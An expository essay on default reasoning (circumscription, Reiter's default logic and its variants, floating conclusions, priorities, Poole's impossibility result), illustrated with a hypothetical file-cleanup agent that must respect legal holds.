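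The remaining answer is to conclude both that Polly flies and that she is not an emu. The agent could not have used the default if she were an emu, so by using it the agent has assumed that she is not one, and may as well conclude this too. Circumscription does this when *emu* varies. So does Theorist, a system built by Poole and others in which defaults are hypotheses that the agent may use as premises. The advantage for the file store is that the assumption is explicit, so somebody who reads "f1 is not under hold" among the agent's conclusions can ask what supports it.

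In the later paper, Poole explains that the agent concludes that an arbitrary individual is not an emu before learning anything about it. If the individual is a bird, the agent would conclude that it flies and so assume that it is not an emu, and if it is not a bird, it is not an emu either.

This gives the agent a reason to discount evidence. Poole adds a default that whatever looks like an emu is an emu, and the fact that Polly looks like one. The commonsense conclusion is that Polly is an emu, but the rule that birds fly now counts against it. The same thing can happen in the file store. Suppose the designers add a default that a file with a case number in its name is under hold, give the two defaults separate aspects, and let *hold* vary. If f1 has a case number, it is either under hold and an exception to the deletion rule, or not under hold and an exception to the case-number rule.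 Each possibility involves one abnormality, so both are minimal. The agent won't delete f1, but it won't report a hold on f1 either, although its only evidence points to one.

The designers could respond by making every file with a case number an exception to the deletion rule. The agent would then conclude that f1 is under hold. But f2 also has a case number, so it would remain an exception even if the legal department has confirmed that it is not under hold. The agent then can't derive permission to delete f2. Poole shows the same side effect with a bird that looks like an emu. The agent can no longer conclude that the bird flies, even though it is known not to be an emu.

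Poole thought that stating the assumptions creates another problem, because the assumptions behind many separate defaults can be impossible to satisfy together. He did not claim to have a solution that works in every case.

### When the agent knows every case

The argument for stating assumptions requires the agent to conclude "Polly is not an emu" when it uses the default on Polly, but not to conclude that there are no emus. A logic could in principle yield such conclusions only about the birds the agent considers, and default logic comes close to doing so.

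In default logic, the rule about birds becomes "if x is a bird, and it is consistent to suppose that x flies, conclude that x flies." The agent can apply it only to individuals that it can prove to be birds. It concludes that Tweety flies, and from the sentence about penguins it infers that she is not one. Etherington and colleagues report that the agent rules out penguins only among the birds it knows about, and leaves open whether there are any elsewhere. Adding "there is a penguin" does no harm here, because the penguin can be a bird that the agent doesn't know about. They add that other ways of writing the default, such as with an abnormality predicate, can make the problem worse.

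Default logic avoids the conclusion that there are no penguins only if there are birds that the agent doesn't know about. Etherington and colleagues note that the conclusion that no known bird is a penguin seems less innocuous as the number of known birds grows, and that if the agent knows all the birds, it follows that there are no penguins. An agent that clears out a file store is in this position because it starts by listing the files. Once every file is on the list, concluding that no known file is under hold amounts to concluding that no file is under hold.

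Counterexample axioms cause trouble here too. Perlis imagines a zookeeper with 1,000 birds on record, at least one of which cannot fly. An agent that applied the default to one bird at a time would conclude that the first 999 fly and the last does not. Similarly, an agent that knew one of its files was under hold, but not which one, could work down the list, derive permission to delete every file but the last, and conclude that the last was under hold. An order that ended with a different file would lead to a different extension, which is a set of beliefs that the agent reaches by applying defaults until it can apply no more consistently. If the agent accepts only what is true in every extension, it gets no permissions, as with circumscription. If it settles on one extension, which file it keeps depends on the order of the list.

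Perlis's human zookeeper does better. He keeps every cage shut because he believes of each bird that it can fly, and he worries when the vet is late because he believes that some of the birds are ill and can't fly. These beliefs can't all be true, but he can act on all of them because he doesn't combine his beliefs about individual birds into the claim that all the birds can fly.

### Overzealousness

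Etherington and colleagues blame these results on what they call overzealousness. In everyday default reasoning, people don't assume abnormalities unless the facts require it. The formal versions go further and assume normality wherever the facts permit it. People need defaults because their knowledge leaves too many questions open, but the formal systems settle more questions than they should. Someone who asks whether Tweety flies doesn't need conclusions about which other birds are penguins, and each extra assumption is one the agent may have to withdraw. Etherington and colleagues therefore proposed restricting default reasoning to the individuals of interest at the time. They called the version for circumscription "scoped circumscription".

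The diagnosis fits "there are no penguins" well, since the agent could conclude that Tweety flies without that belief. It fits "f1 is not under hold" less well because, under the strict rule, the agent may delete f1 only if f1 is not under hold, so this assumption is part of the answer to the agent's question. An agent that is clearing out a whole store will also eventually be interested in every file, so restricting the assumption to files of interest leaves out very few. Etherington and colleagues acknowledge that default assumptions become less advisable when the scope is too broad or when there is evidence that it contains exceptional cases. The lawyer's warning that some file in the store is under hold would be such evidence.

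## Default rules that chain, and exceptions known only as an either-or

The lawyer's warning that some file is under hold stops every deletion if the agent uses circumscription, but may have no effect if it uses default logic. The difference comes from where the rule writer puts the exceptions to a default rule. The risky placement became popular as a way to fix another problem, in which two sensible rules combine to give a bad conclusion.

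### Computing an extension

A default rule in this logic has three parts. The agent must be able to prove the prerequisite and must be unable to disprove the justification, and it may then add the conclusion to its beliefs. A default for deleting temporary files looks like this, with a colon after the prerequisite and a slash before the conclusion:

temporary(x) : may_delete(x) / may_delete(x)

Under this rule, if x is temporary and it is consistent to suppose that the agent may delete x, the agent concludes that it may. The term "justification" is slightly misleading, because the agent needs no evidence for the justification, only a lack of proof against it. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated these conclusions as beliefs that later observations might overturn.

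The justification has to be consistent with everything the agent ends up believing, including conclusions it has yet to draw. Reiter dealt with this circularity by guessing a set of beliefs and then checking the guess. Delgrande, Schaub and Jackson (1993), in *Alternative Approaches to Default Logic*, give the check as a construction in stages, where W contains the facts and strict rules, E is the guess, and Th(Eᵢ) is whatever follows from Eᵢ by ordinary logic:

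- E₀ = W
- Eᵢ₊₁ = Th(Eᵢ) ∪ { γ | α : β / γ is a default, α ∈ Eᵢ, and ¬β ∉ E }

If all the stages together add up to exactly E, then E is an extension.

Suppose f1 and f2 are temporary files, f2 is under hold, and a strict rule forbids the agent from deleting held files. Our guess is that E consists of these sentences, the permission to delete f1, and everything that follows from them.

1. E₀ contains the three facts and the strict rule.
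2. E₁ adds the ordinary consequences of E₀, including that the agent may not delete f2. It also adds the permission to delete f1, because f1 is temporary and nothing in E contradicts the permission. The default does not apply to f2, because E contains the prohibition.
3. E₂ adds what follows from the new permission, such as that f1 is not under hold. Later stages add nothing new.

The stages add up to E, so the guess was right. A guess without the permission for f1 would fail, because the construction would add that permission anyway. A guess that included "f1 is a tax record" would also fail, because no stage would produce that sentence.

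### Two sensible rules, one bad conclusion

In the deletion default, the justification and the conclusion are the same statement. Such defaults are called normal, and Reiter had at first claimed that all naturally occurring defaults are of this kind. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, took the claim back. It held, they found, only for rules considered one at a time. Their example has two normal defaults:

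- High-school dropouts are typically adults.
- Adults are typically employed.

If the agent knows only that John is a dropout, it concludes by the first default that he is an adult, and then by the second that he is employed. It would do the same for any other dropout, so in effect it believes that dropouts are typically employed. Nobody wrote this rule, and it does not follow from what "typically" means, because a typical dropout need not be a typical adult. Reiter and Criscuolo wanted the agent to conclude neither that John is employed nor that he is unemployed.

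Chaining rules can lead to an unintended conclusion even when the first rule is strict. All 21-year-olds are adults, and adults are typically married, but we would not conclude from this that a particular 21-year-old is married.

Different teams in a company could easily write the two rules. Suppose the backup team writes that files exported from the lawyers' case system are typically temporary, because it doesn't want to back them up. The designers of the cleanup agent write that it may typically delete temporary files. Each team is right about its own rule, but an agent with both rules derives permission to delete every export it finds, including one that a lawyer is using for tomorrow's hearing.

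Reiter and Criscuolo repaired the dropout example by writing the exception into the justification of the second default:

adult(x) : employed(x) ∧ ¬dropout(x) / employed(x)

The agent knows that John is a dropout, so the justification is false and the default does not apply to him. If it knows only that Mary is an adult, the default applies, and the agent concludes that she is employed. This default is semi-normal, meaning that its justification contains the conclusion and something more. As with Polly and the emus, the agent does not add the extra part, that Mary is not a dropout, to its beliefs.

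Reiter and Criscuolo would have preferred to keep the rules normal, and sometimes this is possible. If adults are typically not dropouts, the designer can make that a separate default and then write that adults who are not dropouts are typically employed. The agent now has to conclude that Mary is not a dropout before it can conclude that she is employed. This version is more transparent because the assumption appears among the agent's beliefs, but it requires another default that someone is willing to assert. Reiter and Criscuolo thought it unlikely that anyone would write "adults are typically not 21 years old".

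Either repair also requires somebody to notice the problem. An accurate theory in ordinary logic stays accurate when a true sentence is added, but a new default that looks correct can combine with an existing one to produce unintended conclusions. Reiter and Criscuolo proposed a tool that would search for pairs of defaults with conflicting conclusions and prompt the designer to decide what should happen when both apply. The tool would miss the chain in the dropout rules because those rules don't conflict. Catching it would require asking the designer about rules that agree with each other, and a large rule base has many more of those.

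### What the repair costs

A rule base whose defaults are all normal always has at least one extension. With semi-normal defaults this guarantee is gone. Etherington (1983), in *Formalizing Non-Monotonic Reasoning Systems*, gives an example with three defaults in a circle, but says that he could not find a natural situation that fits it. A ring of backups seems to come close. Suppose that copy A has its backup in B, B in C, and C in A, and the designers write three defaults:

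- : may_delete(A) ∧ ¬may_delete(B) / may_delete(A)
- : may_delete(B) ∧ ¬may_delete(C) / may_delete(B)
- : may_delete(C) ∧ ¬may_delete(A) / may_delete(C)

These defaults have no prerequisite, so nothing appears before the colon. Each one lets the agent delete a copy if it is consistent to assume that the backup will stay.

If the guess contains no permissions, all three defaults apply, so the guess is too small. If it contains only the permission to delete A, the default for B still applies, because the guess doesn't include permission to delete C. If it contains the permissions for A and B, the default for A no longer applies, because A's backup may be deleted. The other pairs fail in the same way, and with all three permissions none of the defaults applies, so there is no extension.

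An extension covers the whole rule base, so these three defaults also remove the agent's conclusions about f1, which has nothing to do with the backups. A sceptical agent accepts whatever holds in every extension. When there are no extensions, every statement, including every permission, trivially meets that condition, so the agent needs a special check for this case.

Etherington traced the trouble to this kind of circle, in which a conclusion depends on the absence of something it also helps to produce. He also gave a test, based only on how the rules are written, for identifying a large class of semi-normal rule bases that always have an extension. In the repaired dropout example, "employed" depends on the absence of "dropout", but no rule leads from employment to dropping out, so there is no circle.

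The other drawback of semi-normal defaults is that adding one can remove earlier conclusions. With only normal defaults, adding another leaves every old extension intact or enlarges it, though it may also create new extensions that a sceptical agent has to take into account. Suppose an agent using semi-normal defaults has concluded that Mary, who has no diploma on file, is employed. If the designer adds a default that people with no diploma on file are typically dropouts, the agent concludes that Mary is a dropout and no longer concludes that she is employed.

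Whether this is a drawback depends on the rules. Delgrande and colleagues describe someone who turns to the theatre programme on Channel 19 if the reception might not be poor. On learning that Channel 19 typically has poor reception, the person doesn't bother, which seems reasonable.

It is also what one would want in the file store. Under circumscription, the default that files with a case number are under hold tied with the deletion rule, and the agent reported no hold on f1. Now write the deletion rule as a semi-normal default:

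temporary(x) : may_delete(x) ∧ ¬hold(x) / may_delete(x)

Without a strict rule about held files, the rule base has a single extension, in which f1 is under hold and the agent has no permission to delete it. If the legal department has confirmed that f2 is not under hold, the case-number default does not apply to f2, and the agent may delete it despite its case number. Neither way of writing the rules for circumscription gave the right result for both files.

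### One broken arm, two usable arms

The same form of rule fails badly when the agent knows that there is an exception but not which case it is. Poole showed this with two semi-normal defaults about people's arms:

- : left_usable ∧ ¬left_broken / left_usable
- : right_usable ∧ ¬right_broken / right_usable

Somebody remembers that Matt had a broken arm, but not which one, and adds the fact left_broken ∨ right_broken. We guess that the agent believes this fact and also believes that both arms are usable. To block the default for the left arm, the agent would have to prove that the left arm is broken or not usable. It can't, because it knows only that one arm or the other is broken. The default for the right arm applies for the same reason. The construction produces both conclusions, so the guess is an extension.

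This is the only set of conclusions the rules allow. The agent can never prove from them that a particular arm is broken, so neither default is blocked. It therefore concludes that both of Matt's arms are usable, even though it believes that one of them is broken.

Poole called this "definitely a bug". The agent applies one default by supposing that the left arm is sound and the other by supposing that the right arm is sound. It checks each supposition against its beliefs but not against the other supposition. Since it doesn't add either supposition to its beliefs, it never detects the contradiction. According to Poole, writing the exceptions with an abnormality predicate makes no difference.

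The arms translate directly to the file store. Let f1 and f2 be temporary files, keep the semi-normal deletion rule, and suppose that the lawyer has warned that one of the two is under hold:

hold(f1) ∨ hold(f2)

The agent cannot prove that f1 is under hold, so it derives permission to delete f1. It derives permission to delete f2 in the same way. If it acts on both permissions, it will delete a file that the company has to keep, even though the rule base contained all the information needed to see this. Likewise, if the agent knew only that at least one of a million files was under hold, it would delete all of them.

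Delgrande and colleagues dispute that the behaviour is a bug. They think a justification can also be read as a statement that something is possible, and that the behaviour reflects this reading. For example, someone packing for a trip might use the rules "if it may be hot, take a T-shirt" and "if it may not be hot, take a sweater". If they don't know the weather, they rightly take both, although it can't be both hot and not hot.

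That is a good defence of the logic, but it doesn't apply to the deletion rule. Packing both garments covers either kind of weather, whereas deleting both files guarantees the loss that the hold was there to prevent. The designers of the file store want "f1 is not under hold" to be an assumption that has to be true, but a semi-normal default only requires it to be possible.

### Adding the strict prohibition

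Normal defaults do not have this problem. In Etherington's example, at least one of two objects, A and B, is a block, and a normal default lets the agent assume that an object is not a block. Once the agent concludes that A is not a block, it follows that B is one, so the default no longer applies to B. There are two extensions, one for each assumption, and neither contains both.

A strict rule makes the semi-normal deletion default behave in the same way:

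hold(x) → ¬may_delete(x)

Suppose the agent derives permission to delete f1. The strict rule then implies that f1 is not under hold, and the lawyer's warning implies that f2 is. The agent therefore may not delete f2, and the default for f2 does not apply. This gives one extension, and starting with permission to delete f2 gives the other. A guess with neither permission fails because both defaults would apply, and a guess with both permissions contradicts the warning.

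Two extensions now replace the single bad one, and each permits deleting only one of the two files. A sceptical agent therefore deletes neither. An agent that settles on one extension will still delete a file, and it cannot tell from the rules which choice is safe.

The strict rule lets a warning conflict with the assumptions behind two permissions, but it does not help without a warning. If the lawyer says nothing, the agent concludes that neither file is under hold and deletes both. The rule likewise did not help in the circumscription example where *hold* could vary and nobody had mentioned any holds.

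As a side effect, the strict rule also allows a second extension, in which the agent may delete f1, so f1 is not under hold and the case-number default doesn't apply. This restores the tie between the two extensions. A sceptical agent still leaves f1 alone, but it no longer tells the lawyer that f1 is probably under hold. For an agent that can delete files, this loss seems acceptable.

### The same warning under circumscription

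Circumscription protects both files even without the strict rule, as it did when the lawyer's warning first came up. In every minimal model, a particular file is under hold, so the deletion rule doesn't apply to it. Default logic instead works with sets of beliefs, which can contain "f1 or f2 is under hold" without containing either half.

However, if *hold* can vary, the agent also concludes that only one of the files is under hold, just as it concluded that only one bird in the world does not fly. Eiter and Gottlob (2005), in *Reasoning Under Minimal Upper Bounds in Propositional Logic*, give an example in which such a conclusion leads to another. Alice has a hammer or a nail, or both, and if she has both she will hang a painting. An agent that makes statements false wherever it can will conclude that she has only one of them, and so that she will not hang the painting. They propose also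 admitting some larger models, including the one in which Alice has both. In general, this makes it considerably harder to compute what follows.

Fixing *hold* avoids the conclusion more cheaply, at the usual cost that the agent needs explicit facts about which files are not under hold.

Default logic with the strict rule has the same fault, since exactly one file is under hold in each of its two extensions. Delgrande and colleagues developed a variant, constrained default logic, that avoids this. It keeps a separate record of the justifications and conclusions of the defaults the agent has applied, and the agent may apply another default only if it is consistent with the whole record. After the agent derives permission to delete f1, the record contains "f1 is not under hold". Together with the warning, this implies that f2 is under hold, so the agent cannot derive permission to delete f2.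 The agent does not come to believe that f1 is not under hold, because that assumption stays in the record. The table shows what each method yields from the lawyer's warning if the agent accepts only what holds in every extension or minimal model.

| Method | Files the agent may delete | Files it believes are under hold |
|---|---|---|
| Default logic, semi-normal rule | both | at least one |
| Default logic, strict rule added | neither | exactly one |
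| Constrained default logic, no strict rule | neither | at least one |
| Circumscription, *hold* varied | neither | exactly one |
| Circumscription, *hold* fixed | neither | at least one |

Constrained default logic also guarantees an extension, and adding defaults never destroys existing extensions. This second property brings back the tie between the case number and the deletion rule, because an agent that has assumed there is no hold on f1 can't then apply the default that there is one. Delgrande and Schaub's *Expressing Default Logic Variants in Default Logic* translates the variant into Reiter's original logic, so designers can run it on existing software for that logic instead of writing a new reasoner.

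### When the prerequisite is an either-or

An uncertain prerequisite has the opposite effect from an uncertain exception. Suppose that emus typically run and ostriches typically run, and that Polly is one or the other. The agent can't prove which she is, so neither default applies, and it draws no conclusion about whether she runs. Poole regarded this as a defect. Most people would reason by cases and conclude that she probably runs, whichever she is.

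For emus and ostriches, the argument by cases is sound. Neufeld and Horton (1989), in *Conditioning on disjunctive knowledge*, show that it can fail when the two groups overlap. For example, two classes might each have three science students and two arts students, with the same three science students in both classes but different arts students. Three of the five students in each class study science, but four of the seven people in the two classes together study arts. If all one knows about somebody is that they are in one class or the other, the better guess is arts, even though science is the better guess for each class taken alone.

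Neufeld and Horton prove that, with enough groups, the proportion of items with a given property can be as high as one likes in every group and as low as one likes in all of them together. To apply their construction to a file store, suppose there are 81 project folders, each holding links to the same nine disposable templates and one signed contract of its own. In every folder, nine files out of ten are disposable, but there are only 90 different files in total, and 81 of them are contracts. An agent that argued by cases from "this file belongs to one of the projects" would conclude that the file was disposable, and it would be wrong for nine files out of ten.

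How the file reached the agent also matters. If somebody opened a folder at random and picked a file from it, the file is very likely a template. If somebody picked from a list of all the different files, it is very likely a contract. In both situations, the defaults are the same and the file is known to belong to one of the projects. Neufeld and Horton conclude that whoever writes "typically" has to specify how the typical case is selected. Reiter's logic can at least distinguish "in one of the projects" from "in this particular project", because it applies a default only when the prerequisite has been proved. Circumscription automatically reasons by cases, since the file is in some particular folder in every model, and it would let the agent delete the contract.

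## Rules that conflict, and exceptions that add up

Default rules can contradict each other even when the agent has all the relevant facts. McCarthy took an example from Reiter:

- A Quaker who is not abnormal in aspect 1 is a pacifist.
- A Republican who is not abnormal in aspect 2 is not a pacifist.
- Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican.

If Nixon were normal as both a Quaker and a Republican, he would be a pacifist and also not be one, so he must be abnormal in at least one of these respects. One abnormality is enough to avoid the contradiction, which gives two minimal models. Nixon is an unusual Republican and a pacifist in one model, and an unusual Quaker and not a pacifist in the other. Default logic likewise gives two extensions. Logicians call this example the Nixon diamond, after the shape of its diagram.

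McCarthy's agent concludes only that Nixon is an exception to one rule or the other, which already follows by ordinary logic. McCarthy claimed only that circumscription avoids a contradiction here. A system that denies whatever it can't prove would deny both that Nixon is a pacifist and that he isn't.

### Sceptical and credulous agents

A sceptical agent has no opinion on whether Nixon is a pacifist, because neither answer holds in every minimal model or extension. A credulous agent accepts more. *Skepticism and floating conclusions* (Horty, 2002) describes two ways it can do this. The agent can pick one extension and believe everything in it. Horty thinks people often do this sensibly, but it doesn't settle what a rule base implies, because two agents with the same rules could pick different extensions. Or the agent can accept whatever holds in at least one extension. It then believes that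 Nixon is a pacifist and that he is not, but it never combines the two beliefs, because no extension contains both.

Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, thought credulous reasoning was the wrong way to form beliefs. If two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, nobody would think it rational to pick one and believe him. Some of Pollock's colleagues replied that an agent often has to act. He agreed when the choice was between two equally good picnic sites. But if the evidence is tied between two diseases, and treating the wrong one would make the patient much worse, the doctor may do best to wait. An agent that broke ties by choosing a belief could not tell these situations apart, because it would no longer have a record of its ignorance. Pollock therefore wanted agents to suspend belief first and then decide what to do.

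An agent with one rule for deleting f1 and another for keeping it is in the doctor's position, because waiting costs it little.

### Conclusions that float above the conflict

Sceptical reasoning also produces conclusions that nobody wrote down, even though it sounds safe. In another example that McCarthy took from Reiter, a man lives in his wife's city by one default and in his employer's city by another. One man's wife lives in Vancouver and his employer is in Toronto. If the agent may vary where he lives, there are two kinds of minimal model, one with him in Vancouver and one with him in Toronto. No minimal model has him in a third city, because that would make him an exception to both rules when one exception is enough. "He lives in Vancouver or Toronto" is therefore true in every minimal model, and a sceptical agent accepts it, although it accepts neither rule's conclusion on its own.

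McCarthy admitted that this might seem "not entirely satisfactory". Once we know the man is an exception to one rule, he is more likely to be an exception to both. McCarthy didn't know how to make an agent reason like that, and suggested using the same aspect in both rules as a stopgap. The man's abnormality then cancels both rules, so the agent concludes nothing about where he lives.

Logicians call a statement a floating conclusion if every extension contains it but the arguments for it conflict. Horty's main example against accepting such conclusions concerns a man whose parents are both about to die, leaving half a million dollars each. He wants to put a large deposit on a yacht, and will lose it unless he inherits at least half a million. His extremely reliable brother writes that he will inherit their mother's money and the brother will inherit their father's. His equally reliable sister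 writes that he will inherit their father's money and she will inherit their mother's. He inherits half a million in both extensions, so a sceptical agent would pay the deposit.

Horty was suspicious of this, and so were most people he asked about the case. At least one of the siblings is wrong, so both may be, in which case the man will get nothing. Horty's argument needs only the modest premise that the man should be less confident after the sister's letter than he was with the brother's letter alone. If so, a floating conclusion is less secure than one supported by the same argument in every extension, and a sceptic may reasonably accept only the more secure kind.

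Reasoning by cases would justify the purchase if one of the extensions had to be right, and circumscription builds in that assumption. A model in which both siblings are mistaken is not minimal, because it has two abnormalities when one would be enough. The same step led the agent to conclude that exactly one file was under hold. Horty adds that a system that keeps track of arguments could discard floating conclusions by accepting only arguments that appear in every extension. Circumscription can't do this because it compares models and doesn't keep track of arguments.

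Conflicting defaults could cause an agent to lose a document. Suppose f1 is a scan of a signed contract, and the agent may delete it if the paper original is in the archive or in the vault. The archive's index lists the original as in the archive and not in the vault, while the vault's index lists the reverse. If the agent trusts each index by default, it derives permission to delete f1 in every minimal model. But the disagreement suggests that somebody has lost track of the original, in which case the scan may be the only copy.

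### Whether to accept floating conclusions

In *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, Prakken agreed with Horty about many such cases but didn't think they showed a fault in the logic. His counterexample is Brygt Rykkje, who is presumably Dutch because he was born in Holland, but presumably Norwegian because he has a Norwegian name. Dutch and Norwegian people both tend to like ice skating, so it seems right to conclude that he likes it. The two rules about nationality are statistical regularities, and one clash between them does not make either less reliable.

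By contrast, if one witness testifies that the suspect stabbed the victim and another that he shot him, the contradiction counts against both. Prakken would add a default under which a contradiction between two witnesses is a reason not to rely on either. With this default in the rule base, the agent no longer concludes that the suspect killed the victim.

Horty had considered a different repair, splitting each sibling's letter into two separate claims. This gives four extensions, and in one of them the man inherits nothing. Horty called this "wishful formalization" because the designer tailors the input to get the output he wants. Prakken shared the worry and asked for general criteria for how to formalize such cases. His rule about witnesses is a plausible candidate, since it applies to any pair of witnesses, and McCarthy's shared aspect has much the same effect. If both indexes shared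 an aspect, the agent would have no permission to delete the scan, but someone still has to foresee which sources can discredit each other.

More recently, Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, compared ten examples and proposed accepting floating conclusions by default but rejecting them on either of two grounds. The first is that the conflict discredits the sources, as with the yacht. The second is that a compromise is likely and the conclusion does not follow from it. They accept the conclusion in the Toronto and Vancouver example, about which McCarthy had doubts, because nobody can live halfway between those cities and commute to both. In a variant of Horty's, Carol works in College Park, Maryland, and her husband works in Alexandria, Virginia. The couple may well live in Washington, which lies between the two, so the agent should not conclude that Carol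 lives in College Park or Alexandria.

A compromise between two conflicting reports matters only if it affects the conclusion drawn from them. If Anna reports that a cup is red and Ben reports that it is yellow, it may be orange. Both reports imply that the cup's color has a longer wavelength than blue and that it is a primary color. If the cup is orange, the first conclusion still holds but the second does not.

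Schuster and colleagues relied on their own intuitions and those of people they asked, most of them academics, and did not run a formal study. They also thought the right answer depends so much on context and stakes that it would be very hard to capture in a formal system. Legal systems differ on the point too. If police find stolen jewelry on a man who must have either stolen it or bought it from the thief, a German court may convict him of the lesser offence, while a Dutch court needs evidence of which crime he committed.

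In earlier work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, Horty argued that floating conclusions are acceptable when the value of drawing conclusions outweighs the harm of getting some of them wrong. By that test, an agent could use "he lives in Vancouver or Toronto" to decide where to look up a phone number, but should not delete the scan. An agent using ordinary circumscription cannot apply this test because circumscription does not mark which conclusions are floating.

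### Giving one rule priority

Some conflicts have an obvious winner. McCarthy's canary axioms are these:

- A thing that is not abnormal in aspect 1 does not fly.
- Birds are abnormal in aspect 1.
- A bird that is not abnormal in aspect 2 flies.
- A canary that is not abnormal in aspect 3 flies.
- Tweety is a canary.

All the predicates may vary, and the axioms don't include the fact that canaries are birds. Tweety is abnormal in aspect 1 if she flies and in aspect 3 if she doesn't. Both possibilities are minimal, so the agent cannot conclude that Tweety flies, although anyone reading the axioms would.

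The reader is applying the specificity principle: when two defaults conflict, the one about the narrower class takes precedence. A rule about canaries overrides a rule about things in general, just as a rule about penguins overrides one about birds. A rule may also take precedence on other grounds, such as coming from a more reliable source or, in law, from a higher-ranking or later statute.

McCarthy's way of using such preferences is prioritised circumscription. Write ab ≤₁ ab′ if everything that is abnormal in aspect 1 under the reading *ab* is also abnormal in aspect 1 under *ab′*, and define ≤₃ for aspect 3 in the same way. If avoiding abnormality in aspect 3 has priority, the combined ordering is:

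ab ≤ ab′ if and only if ab <₃ ab′, or else ab =₃ ab′ and ab ≤₁ ab′

This ordering is lexicographic, so the agent compares models by aspect 3 first and looks at aspect 1 only to break a tie. (McCarthy's 1985 draft prints ≤ instead of < in the first half, which would make the second half redundant.) The model in which Tweety flies has no abnormality in aspect 3, so the agent prefers it to the other model and concludes that Tweety flies.

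Priorities also give the results the designers want in a case that circumscription handled badly before. Suppose f1 and f2 both have case numbers in their names, files with case numbers are under hold by default, and the legal department has confirmed that f2 is not under hold. If the agent minimises exceptions to the case-number rule first, and then exceptions to the deletion rule, it concludes that f1 is under hold and derives no permission to delete it. Since f2 is a known exception to the case-number rule, the deletion rule applies to it and the agent may delete it.

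If the designers reverse the priorities, though, the agent concludes that f1 is not under hold and that it may delete f1, even though its only evidence points to a hold. In this case, a wrong ranking is worse than none, because without priorities the tie protected f1.

### Who supplies the ranking

McCarthy hoped that the agent could deduce the ranking from sentences in the rule base about which aspects take priority, but he had not worked out how, and he had no general method for stating priorities. According to Lifschitz, somebody has to choose the priorities for each application, as well as which predicates may vary. The priorities may also have to change when exceptions are added. In one set of McCarthy's bird axioms, allowing for exceptional ostriches meant adding a new aspect and ranking it above all the others.

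Some systems derive a ranking from the rules themselves. *Specifying Plausibility Levels for Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2018) describes a weakness of one such system, System Z. Given that birds fly, birds have beaks, and penguins are birds that don't fly, System Z does not yield the conclusion that penguins have beaks. Because penguins are exceptional in one respect, they lose everything else they would inherit from birds. Logicians call this the drowning problem. The same thing happened in the file store when a hold on a file also exempted it from virus scanning.

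Klassen and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up the abnormalities at each priority level and comparing the totals, starting with the highest level. Designers still have to assign the levels and accept that any n + 1 abnormalities are less plausible than any n at the same level. That assumption can be dangerous. Suppose the agent believes by default what the lawyer writes, and the lawyer writes that at least two files are under hold. If the designers put the lawyer's reliability on the same level as the deletion rule, the agent treats one mistaken lawyer as more plausible than two exceptional files. It concludes that the lawyer is wrong and that it may delete everything.

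Even a complete ranking does not fix the agent's conclusions, because methods differ in how they use it. Take an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses in abstract form, here with files. From lowest to highest priority, the defaults are:

- Exported files are temporary.
- The agent may not delete exported files.
- The agent may delete temporary files.

The agent knows only that f1 is an exported file. A method that always applies the highest-ranked rule available starts with the prohibition, because nothing has yet established that f1 is temporary. It then concludes that f1 is temporary, but the prohibition already blocks the permission to delete it. Brewka and Eiter argue instead that f1 is temporary and the agent may delete it. Delgrande and Schaub regard such a set of rules as incoherent. Prioritised circumscription preserves the two higher-ranked rules, so the agent may not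 delete f1 and concludes that f1 is not temporary.

### How harmless exceptions add up

The conflicts so far were between rules about the same thing, such as flying or deleting. Poole found that defaults about entirely different things can also conflict. He imagined a rule base with a complete list of the kinds of birds in the domain and one fact about Tweety, which is that she is a bird. The designers then add defaults for various purposes:

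- Birds normally fly, but emus and penguins don't.
- Birds are normally of a certain size, which matters to somebody building a cage, but hummingbirds aren't.
- Birds normally nest above the ground, which matters to somebody looking for a nest, but sandpipers don't.
- Albatrosses are exceptional in some other way.

Each default about birds lets the agent conclude that Tweety, a bird, is not one of the kinds that are exceptions to it. If every kind except the canary is an exception to some default, the agent concludes that Tweety is a canary. Nobody wrote that conclusion into the rules, and no evidence about Tweety supports it. Poole was unsure whether this was a bad side effect.

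Now somebody adds that canaries are exceptional because of their bright color, which is true and has nothing to do with flying. Every kind of bird is now exceptional in some respect, so Tweety must be too. In some minimal models she is an emu, normal in size, nesting and color. The agent can therefore no longer conclude that she flies, or that she is normal in any of the other respects.

In the file store, the agent can conclude too much or too little. Suppose every temporary file is a log, a cache, an export or an evidence copy. By default the agent scans, compresses and may delete temporary files, but logs are exempt from scanning, caches from compression and evidence copies from deletion. Knowing only that f1 is temporary, the agent concludes by elimination that it is an export. If another rule lets the agent send exports to an outside contractor, it may now send f1. If somebody then exempts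 exports from a fourth default, about indexing, the agent can no longer conclude that it scans f1, that it compresses f1, or that it may delete or send f1.

Poole came across the problem when Theorist failed to predict things he expected. He expected it to be common in large rule bases, because it arises whenever one can establish that no individual is typical in every respect. He pointed out that no person has average height, IQ and education and the average number of children, although we may want to assume each average separately. Restricting defaults to the individuals of interest, as Etherington and colleagues proposed, would not help, because Tweety is the only bird involved.

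### Four properties that cannot all hold

Poole compared this to the lottery paradox. Each ticket in a large lottery will almost certainly lose, so it seems reasonable to believe of each one that it will lose, yet one of them will win. His theorem concerns four properties that one might expect of any default reasoner:

1. If "things with p normally have q" is one of its defaults, and all it has been told about c is that c has p, it concludes that c has q. Poole calls this the one-step default property.
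2. If it concludes a and it concludes b, it concludes "a and b".
3. Designers can give it either-or facts and any defaults that don't directly conflict.
4. It never concludes anything that it knows to be false.

No reasoner can have all four. To prove this, take the defaults "things with p normally have qᵢ" for i = 1, …, n, together with the fact that nothing has all n of these properties:

∀x (¬q₁(x) ∨ ¬q₂(x) ∨ … ∨ ¬qₙ(x))

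Property 3 allows this rule base. If the reasoner is given p(c) and nothing else about c, it concludes each of q₁(c), q₂(c), …, qₙ(c) by property 1, and all of them together by property 2. This contradicts the fact above, so the reasoner has concluded something it knows to be false, which violates property 4.

In the Tweety example, p is being a bird, and the qs are flying, having a normal size and so on. Poole sorted the existing systems by the property each one gives up.

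| Property given up | Systems | Result for Tweety |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the one-step default | circumscription; default logic that requires every extension | the agent can't conclude that she flies |
| 2, joining conclusions | many systems based on probability; default logic that accepts any extension | it concludes that she has each typical property, but not that she has them all |
| 3, either-or facts | inheritance networks, which are diagrams of classes and their usual properties | designers can't state that every bird is exceptional somehow |
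| 4, no known falsehoods | none that Poole knew of | it would conclude that she is typical in every respect |

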